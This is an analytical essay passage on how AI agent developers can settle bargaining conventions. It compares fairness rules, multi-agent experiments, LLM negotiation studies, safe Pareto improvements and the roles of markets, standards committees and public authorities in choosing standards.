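| Kalai-Smorodinsky (share of best possible gain) | 100%, 50% | 50%, 100% | 75%, 75% | Coin |

Economists call the first two rules utilitarian and egalitarian. The third, from Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. If the developers use the long period with probability p, their average gains are 2 + 2p and 2 − p, and the product is highest when p = 1/2. The fourth, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could gain. Here those maximum gains are 4 for one developer and 2 for the other.

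In the original offer game, these rules don't conflict. The total is 5 whichever period the developers use, and the other three rules all favour the coin. Some unequal games are easy too. In the earlier extreme game, with payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), the first answer has the higher total, the higher smallest payoff and the higher product. A player who always insisted on the second answer could not defend this as impartial. The smallest-payoff rule would, however, allow a lottery that picks the second answer a third of the time, because it gives both players 10⅓.

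The last two rules agree on the coin here only because each developer has half its gain in dispute. In the earlier example of trading concessions, three days was worth 4 to one developer and 2 to the other, and an hour was worth 2 and 3, so the first had half its gain in dispute and the second had a third. The sum and the Nash product would then select three days every time. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would select it 60% of the time, and the smallest-payoff rule only a third of the time.

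### What each rule gives up

All four rules treat the parties alike and choose only Pareto-optimal outcomes. They differ on three further properties, or axioms.

| Property | Sum | Smallest payoff | Nash product | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one party's units leaves the choice unchanged | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adding an answer that the rule doesn't choose leaves the choice unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
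| Raising a payoff never makes anyone worse off | No | Yes | No | Only in a weaker form |

Suppose an analyst records the seller's developer's payoffs in units a quarter the size. The long period becomes (4, 4) and the short one (2, 8). The short period now has the larger sum and the long one has the larger minimum payoff, so changing the units has reversed the choice under both rules. The other two rules still select the coin, which is a good reason to use them when the developers have no common unit. When both can state their payoffs in dollars, this insensitivity to units looks like a fault, because the rules also ignore whether one side has a thousand times as much at stake.

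None of the rules would select a third period worth 1 to the buyer's developer and 2.4 to the seller's. But adding it would raise the most that the seller's developer could gain, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would use the long period 36% of the time instead of 50%. A party could exploit this by proposing an extreme option that it never expects anyone to adopt.

The third property matters when circumstances improve. If the long period becomes worth 6 to the buyer's developer instead of 4, maximising the Nash product means using it 75% of the time, and the seller's developer's average payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.25. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, that average falls to about 1.43. Stastny and colleagues say this rule has the third property, but it guarantees only that a party won't lose when its own prospects improve and the other's best possible payoff stays the same. Under the smallest-payoff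 rule, the seller's developer still gets 2, so it loses nothing. The buyer's developer can object that under this rule no gain to itself, however large, would justify even a small loss to the other side.

The rules also differ in whether a strong fallback leads to a better deal. If the buyer's developer could get 1 without a shared rule, maximising the Nash product would result in the long period 75% of the time, while the result of maximising the sum would not change. One developer might call the Nash result realistic, and another a reward for power.

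Developers can use a payment to agree on a period even if they disagree about what is fair. If the buyer's developer pays the seller's developer between 1 and 2 for accepting the long period, both do at least as well as under the short one, though they can still disagree about the exact amount.

### Agents trained on different rules

Stastny and colleagues trained agents on four games. A repeated prisoner's dilemma had one obvious way to cooperate, and so did a game in which a player gets 1 for any coin it collects but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of its colour. The other two games had several. One was a repeated version of the unequal game above, where nobody can gain from a mismatch, so a failure can't be due to cheating. The other was the coin game from the previous section, in which players must work together to collect some of the coins.

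They used two learning algorithms. The first, LOLA, adjusts an agent's behaviour while taking into account how the other agent will learn from it, and has no explicit welfare function. The second, a form of tit-for-tat, trains one way of behaving that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that punishes the other player. The agent switches to punishment when it detects cheating. Some of these tit-for-tat agents maximised the sum of the payoffs, and others the sum minus a penalty for inequality.

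A pair scored 1 if it did as well as possible as measured by at least one of the welfare functions in use, and 0 if cooperation failed. In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated. In the unequal games, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than training partners, and those with different functions did much worse. LOLA agents also did worse with separately trained partners in the repeated unequal game, because different training runs settled on different outcomes.

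When two agents follow different fairness rules, how well they cooperate can depend heavily on which agent holds which rule. In the unequal coin game, two separately trained tit-for-tat agents that both disliked inequality scored 0.95, and two that both maximised the sum scored 0.82. When the first player maximised the sum and the second disliked inequality, the score was only 0.12, but with the rules swapped it was 0.92. This is probably because the first player benefits more from the shared coins. If it maximises the sum, it punishes the second player for taking extra coins to even things out. With the rules swapped, the second player doesn't ask for extra coins. If so, disagreement about fairness does the most harm when each side holds the principle that favours it, which is also when companies seem most likely to disagree.

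These were small neural networks from 2021, and each agent knew the other's payoffs exactly. The researchers also discarded some training runs, including runs where agents meant to maximise the sum of payoffs learned the equal outcome instead. In the unequal coin game, most LOLA agents learned similar, fairly equal behaviour, so pairing agents with nominally different rules did little extra harm.

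### Fairness among language-model agents

Developers can tell a language model to be fair without giving it a formula. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) reports 1,080 trials in which agents bargained over road space. The agents agreed in 69.4% of trials, and generally agreed more often when their instructions emphasised fairness than when both agents were aggressive.

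*Sharing the Road* (2026), a companion study, measured how often agents agreed when only one of them had the fairness instruction. The rate differed by 29 percentage points depending on whether that agent represented the autonomous or the human-driven vehicles. When the agents had no knowledge about traffic, the gap fell to 16 points. The paper suggests that an agent may take fairness to mean accommodating different safety needs instead of simply giving up space. Two developers could therefore both write "be fair" and get agents that follow different rules. The result resembles the one-sided failure in the coin game, but it is weaker evidence of disagreement about fairness, because an aggressive agent isn't following a rival principle.

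Models also divide resources equally where it makes little sense. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents shared resources for projects with different needs. Both agents asked for the same quantity in 12.5% of rounds, and in nearly half of those rounds a better outcome was available. Equal quantities don't guarantee equal payoffs, so equal division doesn't reliably satisfy even the smallest-payoff rule.

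The choice of rule can also change which model looks better. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 negotiation tasks. Claude came close to the highest possible total in 21.2% of them and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%, but many of Claude's deals were lopsided. When the researchers also required a reasonably even split, measured by the Nash product, each model succeeded about 8% of the time.

Models may need a list of options to apply a principle well. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that models' divisions didn't match people's preferences and that the models failed to use money to reduce inequality. Some behaved very differently when they could choose from a menu of divisions instead of devising their own. A developer that wants its agent to follow the Nash product might do better to calculate the options in code than to state the principle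 in a prompt.

### Letting an agent accept several rules

Stastny and colleagues propose that an agent should be able to switch between welfare functions. Their modified tit-for-tat agent works as follows:

1. The developer gives the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions, and the agent starts with one of them.
2. When the other agent behaves unexpectedly, the agent checks whether that behaviour fits a different welfare function.
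3. If it does, the agent draws again from its own set.
4. If the other agent is cheating, the agent punishes it.

Before punishing another player, an agent has to check whether that player is trying to follow a different impartial rule. The original agent in the coin game sometimes mistook such attempts for cheating.

If two agents both accept the long-period and short-period rules, and each picks one at random again after every mismatch, they have a 50% chance of matching on each draw and need two draws on average. An agent can favour the rule its developer prefers, but matching takes longer if the other agent favours the other rule. If there is no rule that both agents accept, they never match this way.

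In the repeated unequal game, pairs that shared at least one rule came close to the best possible payoffs. In the coin game, the pairing that had scored 0.12 rose to 0.69 when only the second player accepted both rules, and to 0.91 when the first player or both players did.

Telling honest disagreement from cheating was easier in these games than it would be in a market, because the agents knew each other's payoffs and had a short list of possible rules. A seller's agent that always asks for the short period could be following the smallest-payoff rule or pursuing its own interest. A buyer's developer could check whether the agent still follows that rule on other questions, where it would work against the seller.

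### Why stubborn agents do better

A flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn agent's rule. We assume that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either period, and ignore the few mismatches before they settle. The developers' choice between stubborn and flexible agents then has these payoffs.

| | Seller's agent: flexible | Seller's agent: stubborn |
|---|---|---|
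| **Buyer's agent: flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Buyer's agent: stubborn** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken. If the seller's agent is flexible, the buyer's developer gets 4 by building a stubborn agent and 3 by building a flexible one. If the buyer's agent is flexible, the seller's developer gets 2 by building a stubborn agent and 1.5 by building a flexible one. So each developer has a reason to build a stubborn agent if it expects the other to build a flexible one, but if both build stubborn agents, neither developer gets anything.

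Better design can't fully remove this problem. Stastny and colleagues derive a limit on what agents can get when each holds to a different equilibrium. If the seller's agent holds to the short period as part of an equilibrium, no buyer's agent can get more than 2 from it. Otherwise the buyer's developer would gain by departing from the short-period rule, so that rule wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same argument, a seller's agent can't get more than 1 from a buyer's agent that holds to the long period. An agent that exceeds these limits against many kinds of partner must sometimes concede, which gives its partners a reason to hold out.

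Language models often give way without any such calculation. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that language models accepted most offers, while agents built to calculate their expected gains rejected many and pushed for more. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), general-purpose models earned little as buyers when the seller begged, insulted them or refused to compromise. Against an insulting seller, an agent trained specifically to bargain scored 0.501, while the best general-purpose model scored 0.139.

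Training an agent to resist insults is sensible, but it could also make the agent reject a fair rule that its developer dislikes. A developer that tests its agent mainly against accommodating models will find that stubbornness works, and may not discover the drawbacks until rivals have trained their agents the same way.

### Improving on whatever would have happened

Developers can avoid some of these losses without agreeing on what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the game, or to the agents' instructions, that leaves every party at least as well off as without the change, however the agents would have behaved. This is useful because, as *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains, someone can prefer one game to another without predicting how people will play either.

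One version uses renegotiation between programs, which DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, illustrate with two agents scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 and 1 to their users, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 each. If the agents choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get 0. The agents can read each other's code, but if each developer expects the other's agent to yield to a stubborn one, both may still submit agents that always demand their favourite slot. Renegotiation adds a step before the agents act:

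1. Each agent checks whether the other is also willing to renegotiate. If not, it acts as it would have anyway.
2. If both are willing, they work out what their original strategies would produce.
3. If the result would be a mismatch and both have named the same better outcome, such as the third slot, they choose that.
4. Otherwise they follow their original strategies.

An agent of this kind gives up its demand only after checking that the demand would have failed and that the other agent will give up its demand too. An agent that refuses to renegotiate therefore gets no concession from it.

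The agents still have to name the same better outcome, which could bring back the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each agent list several acceptable outcomes, depending on what the other would accept, and the agents then choose from the overlap. Which method they use to choose is a pure coordination question, because a developer can get the same results under any method by changing its list.

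They prove that, under certain assumptions, developers will be willing to renegotiate at least until each party gets the lowest payoff it could have in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the scheduling game, that payoff is 1 for each developer. In the unequal offer game, it is 2 for the buyer's developer and 1 for the seller's, which is what each would get under the other's favourite rule. The developers still disagree about how to divide any gains above these payoffs.

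The proof assumes that agents can read each other's code exactly, that everyone knows the payoffs and that developers submit their agents at the same time. It also assumes that developers are confident nobody will treat an agent worse for being willing to renegotiate. This last assumption is open to doubt, because developers who know they will still get something after a mismatch have less to lose by making their original strategies more stubborn.

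A second version keeps the incentives the same. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, have the parties play a substitute game with the same structure as the original but better payoffs. Before playing, they sign a binding agreement about what to do and pay after each result. Applied to the unequal offer game, their method allows this agreement:

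| What the agents choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both "long" | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Both "short" | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Different answers | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

If both agents choose "short", they use the long period and the buyer's developer pays the seller's developer 1. If they choose different answers, they use the long period in 40% of cases, and the seller's developer gives the buyer's developer the 1 it earns. In the other 60%, they deliberately let the trade fail, because both agents would have more reason to insist on their own answer if a mismatch did no harm. The buyer's developer's share in dispute is still (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2, and the seller's developer's payoffs are unchanged.

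The seller's developer therefore gains nothing from signing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an improvement of this kind can benefit a party only under certain conditions, which the seller's developer doesn't meet here. Its payoff in the outcome with the highest total is neither its best nor its worst, so any rescaling that raises one of its other payoffs lowers another. The original offer game allows no such improvement for either side, because both matches already have the highest total and each developer's payoff differs between them. When several improvements are possible, the parties still have to agree on one. In randomly generated games, payments made improvements available more often but also made it harder to choose between them.

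The method also relies on players treating two games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this as a formal assumption. People don't always meet it. In the pizza experiment, unequal payoffs alone made them match less often. Developers could program agents to be more consistent than people, but language models may not be by default.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether models can show this kind of consistency when someone threatens them. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless the business leaves a market. The business could have its agent respond to a threat to burn $100 exactly as it would to the threat of advertisements. A rival that threatened to burn the money would be as likely to get its way, but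 carrying out that threat would not harm the business.

Across 101 scenarios, telling models to respond to the substitute threat as they would to an ordinary one worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, as did a procedure with three separate prompts. The first detects the substitute threat, the second rewrites it as an ordinary one, and the third asks for a response without showing the substitute. The three-prompt procedure also had fewer side effects. In situations that involved burning money but no threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and the scenarios offered only two responses, giving in or refusing. A real rival would also have reason to use the harmless threat only if it believed that the agent takes both threats equally seriously.

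## Who should choose: markets, committees or public authorities

Developers who disagree about which convention to adopt may also disagree about who should choose it. They can leave the choice to the market, where each company builds what it likes and hopes the others follow. They can negotiate in a committee, such as an IETF working group. Or a public authority, such as a regulator or legislature, can choose for them. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) groups governments with large customers and dominant companies, because any of these can sometimes impose a standard on everyone else.

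### Rushing in a market, holding out in a committee

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares markets and committees using a model of two firms that want to match but prefer different technologies. In the notation of Farrell and Simcoe's later survey, a firm gets B if each firm adopts its own favourite, C if both adopt the other's favourite, and C + D if both adopt its own. C is larger than B, so matching is worthwhile, and D is the extra payoff from matching on one's own favourite. In the offer game, where two developers disagree about how long a quote should bind, B is 0, C is 2 and D is 1.

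In the committee, neither firm adopts anything until they agree. In each round, each firm insists or gives way, and if both insist, they meet again. Economists call this a war of attrition, because the firm that can wait longer wins.

In the market, a firm either waits or irrevocably adopts its own favourite. If only one firm adopts, the other follows, because it prefers following (C) to a mismatch (B). If both adopt at once, they are stuck with a mismatch. This is the grab-the-dollar game, in which a player who reaches for the dollar alone gets it, but both lose if they reach together.

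A simplified version with the offer game's payoffs shows the trade-off. Each extra round reduces all payoffs by 10%, and neither developer has any reason to expect the other to yield. In the committee, if both give way at once, they still haven't agreed on a period and have to try again. Let p be the probability that a developer gives way in a given round, and V what each expects from the process. The two choices are worth

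giving way: 2(1 − p) + 0.9pV

insisting: 3p + 0.9(1 − p)V

A developer randomizes between the two options only if both are worth V, which gives p ≈ 0.16 and V ≈ 1.96. In the market, let a be the probability of adopting in a given round and M the expected payoff. Adopting is worth 3(1 − a) and waiting is worth 2a + 0.9(1 − a)M. Both must equal M, so a ≈ 0.42 and M ≈ 1.75.

| How the developers choose | Average rounds | Chance of a match | Expected payoff for each |
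|---|---|---|---|
| Market: adopt or wait | 1.5 | 74% | 1.75 |
| Committee: insist or give way | 3.7 | 100% | 1.96 |
| Mixture: adopt, insist or give way | 1.5 | 83% | 1.98 |
| Public coin toss at the start | 1 | 100% | 2.50 |

Farrell and Saloner's own model leads to the same ordering. The committee is slower than the market but more likely to produce a match, and a mixture of the two does better than either. In the mixture, a developer can end a stalled negotiation by going ahead alone, and the other then follows. Developers collide less often than in the market because they can also give way in the talks. With these numbers, the mixture has only a tiny advantage over the committee, but it takes less than half as many rounds. Farrell and Simcoe see similar logic in the IETF's motto of "rough consensus and running code", meaning that companies should start experimenting before a committee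 has resolved every issue.

The first three methods all leave each developer with less than 2, the payoff from accepting the other's favourite immediately. In equilibrium, a developer is willing to give way only if that is as good as fighting, and giving way can never earn it more than 2. The two developers are fighting over one unit of payoff, but delay and mismatches reduce their combined payoff by about 1.5 units in the market and by slightly more than one unit with either of the other two methods.

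The result changes if both sides expect the same one to yield. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, note that a war of attrition can also have an equilibrium in which one player never concedes and the other concedes immediately. They suggest that IBM may once have been the player that never concedes in computing, and AT&T in American telecommunications. A dominant company can thus spare everyone a long negotiation while taking the disputed gain for itself.

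Committees also tend to start too late. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* points out that members often have vested interests in incompatible positions by the time a committee meets. Meeting earlier helps, but companies have little reason to contribute work before they see a commercial opportunity, so early standards depend heavily on universities and government laboratories.

### When waiting reveals the better answer

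A coin toss does best in the table because both periods have the same total value. If one proposal is better than the other, a toss may pick the worse one, and Farrell and Simcoe's 2009 model covers this case. Each side privately knows the quality of its own proposal. If a proposal of quality q wins, its sponsor gets Wq and the other side gets Lq, with W larger than L. A side with a poor proposal has less to gain from winning, so it concedes sooner, and the better proposal wins.

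The value lost to delay depends on vested interest, v = (W − L)/L. In the offer game W is 3 and L is 2, so v is 1/2. Assume that each proposal's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the worse proposal has quality m, their formula implies that a fraction (1 − m²)^v of the value remains by the time its sponsor concedes. The delay destroys 20% of the value when m = 0.6 and 56% when m = 0.9. It is therefore longest when either proposal would have been a good choice.

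Averaged over all possible qualities, picking the better proposal at once would yield 0.67, and tossing a coin would yield 0.50. The committee yields 0.59 when v is 1/2, so it does better than the coin toss. But once more than about 58% of each side's gain is in dispute, the delays lose more value than the better choice adds, and the coin toss yields more than the committee.

Farrell and Simcoe find that it can be better still to let the parties argue for a while and then choose a proposal at random. They describe three realistic ways to do this. A neutral committee member could hold a tie-breaking vote. A large customer or dominant company could bypass the committee and get the market started on one proposal. A government agency could set a deadline, adopt any consensus the industry reaches by then, and otherwise choose for itself. Whoever steps in doesn't need to know which proposal is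 better. But parties that believe they have a good proposal will oppose a random choice, so the rule has to be in place before anyone knows whose proposal it would hurt. For example, the group choosing a video codec for browsers considered a coin toss only after its members were entrenched.

Standards bodies could in principle avoid the delay by letting one side pay the other to concede. Farrell and Simcoe explain that these bodies discourage such payments, partly because consumers are seldom represented and competition authorities might object. Companies might also submit weak proposals in the hope of being paid to withdraw them.

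### Did commercial stakes slow internet standards?

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) tests whether conflict slows committees, using IETF records from 1993 to 2003, when the internet was becoming a commercial platform. Simcoe measured the commercial stakes in each committee by the private sector's share of participation, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Each additional percentage point was associated with 7.8 more days to produce a standard. The private-sector share rose by 30 points during the 1990s, so the estimate implies about eight months of extra deliberation for a typical standard.

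Growing committees might have slowed down for other reasons, such as a backlog of paperwork. To allow for this, Simcoe compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing them as standards. These go through the same publication process, often in the same committee, but companies have less reason to fight over them. A backlog would delay both kinds of document, so it could not explain the difference if commercial participation slowed only the standards. The comparison is good, but it can't rule out that commercially important standards were also technically harder in ways that the other documents were not.

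Delay can help, because a proposal can improve while people argue about it. In Simcoe's bargaining model, a committee takes too long on average only if its members disagree about who should win and concessions compensate them less efficiently than cash would. If concessions worked as well as cash, the committee would stop at the best time for its members as a group, however strong the conflict. Consistent with the second condition, proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, perhaps because these authors had less to offer in return for agreement. The published version, Simcoe (2012), likewise attributes the slowdown in standards production to distributional conflict.

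The delays in the AI Preferences working group fit this pattern. We can't use the IETF's experience in the 1990s to estimate how many days a company's interest adds to an argument about AI agents, but it suggests that hiring better editors or scheduling more meetings won't remove most of the delay, because members need something they can concede.

### What markets and public authorities add

When two firms fight over a standard in the market, they also harm other people. Customers who fear buying the losing technology may buy neither. Farrell and Simcoe cite evidence that the announcement of a rival disc format called DIVX temporarily slowed the adoption of DVDs, and that a similar dispute delayed the adoption of faster modems. The modem companies eventually agreed on a standard that combined elements of both systems.

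But markets can reveal that a shared answer wasn't necessary. Bluetooth's designers meant it for home networking, where it lost to Wi-Fi, but manufacturers later used it in headsets and keyboards. If a committee had forced everyone to choose between the two in advance, it would have lost a useful technology. For agents, a market trial could similarly show that buyers of aircraft parts and buyers of groceries need different offer periods.

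Public authorities can act quickly and can bind companies that would otherwise hold out. Farrell and Simcoe think their involvement is least controversial when coordination is very valuable and it is fairly clear which option is better, as with daylight-saving time or which side of the road to drive on. Setting technical standards is riskier because officials may lack expertise or be captured by companies, and the market may get locked into the officials' choice. An authority can reduce these risks by setting a deadline, listing the affected parties, and leaving engineers to write the format.

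### Power decides who wins, and time decides how long it takes

Governments face the same choice among themselves, usually with no higher authority to settle it. Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that their problem is often less how to reach an efficient agreement than which one to choose. In the offer game, both periods are Pareto-optimal, so efficiency can't explain why one prevails. Krasner's explanation was that powerful states can influence who takes part, who moves first, and what the others stand to lose by refusing.

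For agent conventions, Krasner's argument implies that the shared rule will favour the companies with the most users or the best fallbacks if no rule is agreed. A company whose agents make most of the purchases in a market could adopt its preferred offer period first and expect sellers to follow. It could also host the meetings where companies write the specification, or show a seller's products more prominently if the seller adopts its rule. A rule chosen in these ways can still be efficient, so power may have shaped the choice of a convention even if that convention benefits everyone.

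The argument is easy to misuse, because anyone can call the winner powerful afterwards. A proper test would measure, before the outcome is known, each company's users, its fallback and its ability to move first. The argument would also have to account for cases where powerful companies give up control, as Google did when it handed the A2A message format to a foundation. Google may have given up sole power to change the format in return for wider use of a design it had already shaped.

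Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, asks why such disputes drag on. Researchers had usually argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other for cheating. Fearon points out that a long future also gives states reason to fight harder over the terms, so an agreement that will last for decades can be harder to reach even though it is easier to enforce.

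The same arithmetic applies to developers. If a developer gives way now, it gets 2 a year for T years. If it holds out for a year, it gets nothing that year, and then either wins and gets 3 a year, with probability x, or gives way and gets 2. Ignoring the lower value of later payoffs, holding out is better if

(T − 1)(2 + x) > 2T, which means x > 2/(T − 1).

| Years the rule matters | Chance of winning that justifies a year's wait |
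|---|---|
| 3 | Never worthwhile |
| 5 | More than 50% |
| 11 | More than 20% |
| 21 | More than 10% |

So developers should settle a temporary rule faster than a permanent one, even if the same amount is in dispute each year. The reply, which Fearon traces to the political scientist Duncan Snidal, is that the value of a stable agreement will usually outweigh concern about its exact terms. That is plausible when the share in dispute is small. In the timestamp game nothing is in dispute, so no one has a reason to wait, however long the rule will last.

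Fearon also thinks negotiators usually have to bargain over terms first and then enforce them, so he doubts that they face either a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma. With the ban on bluffing, developers had to agree on what counted as a lie before they could stop anyone from lying.

The offer rule is self-enforcing because a developer gains nothing by breaking it alone, so developers can agree to review it after two years without weakening anyone's reason to comply. A ban on bluffing may instead depend on each developer's fear of losing future cooperation, so an early expiry date could make cheating more attractive. Frequent reviews would still give developers more chances to fight, even over the offer rule.

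### Competing ways for an agent to buy something

Checkout for shopping agents shows the market and negotiation working at the same time. When a person buys something online, the seller's page collects the order and the payment. An agent needs a way to submit them without the page, and the seller needs to know that the customer authorised the purchase. Within four months, large companies announced three open specifications for parts of this task.

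| Specification | Announced | Main backers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | September 2025 | Google, with more than 60 companies including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal | Signed proof of what the customer authorised |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | September 2025 | OpenAI and Stripe | Completing a purchase through an AI assistant |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | January 2026 | Google, with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart | Shopping from finding a product to support after the sale |

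AP2 and UCP are designed to work together, so the main overlap is between ACP and UCP. OpenAI launched ACP with a feature that let people buy within ChatGPT, and said it would charge sellers a small fee on completed purchases. Stripe, which processes payments, supplied a way for an agent to pay without seeing the customer's card details. Google wanted people to be able to buy through its search engine and Gemini assistant. Each company gains if sellers build for the place where it reaches customers. Sellers want to reach those customers but remain the company they buy from, and both specifications allow this.

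By January 2026, some companies backed more than one format. Stripe, which wrote ACP with OpenAI, also endorsed UCP, and Etsy and Shopify were partners in both OpenAI's launch and Google's. Farrell and Simcoe call this multi-homing and give the example of shops that accept several payment cards, so that a customer who carries only one can almost always pay. Some of the companies that connect buyers and sellers had therefore converged, though the formats remained separate. Such arrangements can change within months, as when IBM folded its own message format into A2A.

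Multi-homing lowers the stakes of the dispute, but it helps large sellers more than small ones. Suppose a seller would get 0.6 a year in revenue from agents if they all used one format, and supporting each format costs 0.4 a year. With one shared format, the seller makes a profit of 0.2. If its customers' agents are split evenly between two formats, supporting either brings in only 0.3, so the seller supports neither. A seller ten times as large, with the same cost per format, would support both and make a profit of 5.2. Payment processors and shop platforms can reduce this problem by building each connection once for thousands of small sellers, though these sellers then depend more on the platform.

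Krasner's argument is a reason to watch which company controls access to the most buyers, and Fearon's suggests that companies will fight harder over terms they expect to last. Choosing names for the message fields is close to pure coordination, so a committee could do it quickly. Interests conflict more over fees, customer data and responsibility for an agent's mistaken purchase. Companies might find it convenient to assign that responsibility in a technical specification, but shoppers have much more at stake in it than in the message format, so a public authority has a better claim to decide it.

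### Does ending a mismatch give someone the right to choose?

A public authority could also be wrong, so its claim to decide needs a defence. The legal philosopher John Finnis gave one in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). He thought that a group that wants to act together has to choose among several reasonable plans, and can do so only by unanimity or by authority. Unanimity is rare, so if somebody can settle the matter for the common good and others will go along, that ability is itself a reason to treat the decision as binding, within limits set by justice.

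The argument is strongest when delay hurts everyone and no proposal is clearly best. If a regulator orders quotes to bind for three days, the seller's developer can complain that it wanted an hour, but it still does better than with a mismatch. The buyer's developer could have complained that it wanted three days if the regulator had chosen an hour. If either complaint were a sufficient reason to disobey, neither developer would get anything.

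McAdams argues that law can change behaviour just by making one answer stand out. People then follow it because they expect others to, even if they feel no duty to obey and nobody would punish them for refusing. This makes a regulator's announcement useful in the offer game as well as in the timestamp game. Experiments on focal points suggest that the announcement would have to be very clear, since small differences in payoff greatly reduced people's ability to match each other's choices.

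One objection to Finnis is that a reason to follow a rule doesn't prove that its author had the right to make it. A developer that builds in a three-day rule first and refuses to change it also ends the mismatch, and the other side has the same reason to comply, but nobody would say that the other side has a duty to obey. Finnis can answer that an authority has to act for the common good, while the stubborn developer acts for itself. This answer is fair, but it means that the power to end a mismatch is not enough to give someone authority. Somebody also has to judge whether the authority considered everyone's interests, and the parties may disagree about that too.

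In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron started from the fact that people often need a common rule but disagree in good faith about what it should be. He called these conditions the circumstances of politics. Since nobody can show the others that their own view is right, Waldron thought the respectful way to decide is a procedure that gives each person's opinion equal weight, such as a majority vote. Those who lose can still think the result is wrong, but they can't say their opinions were ignored.

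Waldron's case is strong where an expert choice would be disguised favouritism. Either offer period would end the mismatch, so the need for a rule doesn't give the seller's developer a reason why it had to be three days, but a vote does. With a vote, nobody has to pretend that everyone agreed, as committees that decide by consensus sometimes must.

But the parties may disagree about the procedure as much as about the answer. Many small sellers could outvote a few large agent developers if each company had one vote, but the developers would win if votes were weighted by users. Waldron's principle of equal respect applies to people, so it doesn't justify giving each company an equal vote. A simple majority vote also doesn't measure how much each side cares. If six parties would each gain 0.1 from the long period and four would each lose 1, the long period wins the vote even though the six gain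 0.6 in total and the four lose 4.

In pure coordination, it matters very little who chooses. If a regulator, a standards committee or an engineer with a popular website picks the calendar string for timestamps, nobody is worse off than under another format. A developer could object that it had no vote, but it would have lost nothing, and a vote would have delayed the benefit to everybody. Finnis's argument is sufficient on its own here. In distributive conflict, ending the mismatch justifies having a rule but not the particular rule chosen, so whoever chooses also needs a fair procedure or a good reason for how the rule divides the gain. McAdams similarly argues that a law that solves a prisoner's dilemma can make everyone better off, while a law that settles a coordination game often has to favour some people's preferences over others', which requires a contestable theory of fairness.

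A single process can combine the two views when speed matters. A regulator could impose a temporary offer period to stop trades from failing, and give the parties two years to agree on a procedure for replacing it. The temporary rule should leave nobody with much to gain from delay. If the regulator picks three days, which the buyer's developer prefers, that developer can keep the rule by blocking every replacement. Alternating the period from deal to deal, or choosing it by a public coin toss for each deal, would give neither side a reason to stall.

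### People who weren't in the room

A convention also binds people who had no part in choosing it, some because taking part was too expensive. Farrell and Simcoe's 2009 paper quotes an estimate that a medium to large company that uses standards spends about $50,000 a year on each standards body it joins, and reports that Hewlett-Packard and Sun each belonged to more than 150 in 2003. Firms with a vested interest are the most willing to pay, so they tend to be over-represented. A small shop affected by a checkout format can't afford to join even one such body, and a shopper is unlikely to know that the body exists.

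Others are absent because they don't exist yet. A company founded in 2028 will have to follow the offer period that today's companies chose, and, as with the seller's developer, its compliance won't be a sign of consent. Committees therefore can't show that absent parties accept a rule by pointing to how many of them follow it.

*Coordination on Formal vs. de facto Standards* (Belleflamme, 2000) starts from the common view that standards from formal organisations have more legitimacy than those from the market, but take longer. Formal standards earn that legitimacy only if more interests are represented in the organisation than in the market. Open meetings don't achieve this if only a few companies can afford to send people. Some organisations try to prevent any one group from approving a standard alone by reserving places for neutral parties and requiring more than a simple majority.

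For timestamps, it is probably enough to publish the format and let newcomers use it without a fee, provided someone has checked that users are indifferent between formats. For the offer period, absent sellers and shoppers need someone to argue for them and, if necessary, delay the decision. A public authority can do this even when it doesn't choose the rule. It could require evidence of the effect on small sellers, fund a consumer group's participation, or refuse to let companies rely on a standard as a legal defence until the absent sellers and shoppers have had a hearing. People who arrive later need a set date on which they can reopen the question. Everyone who will then be subject to the rule should have a vote, including those who joined after the companies wrote it.
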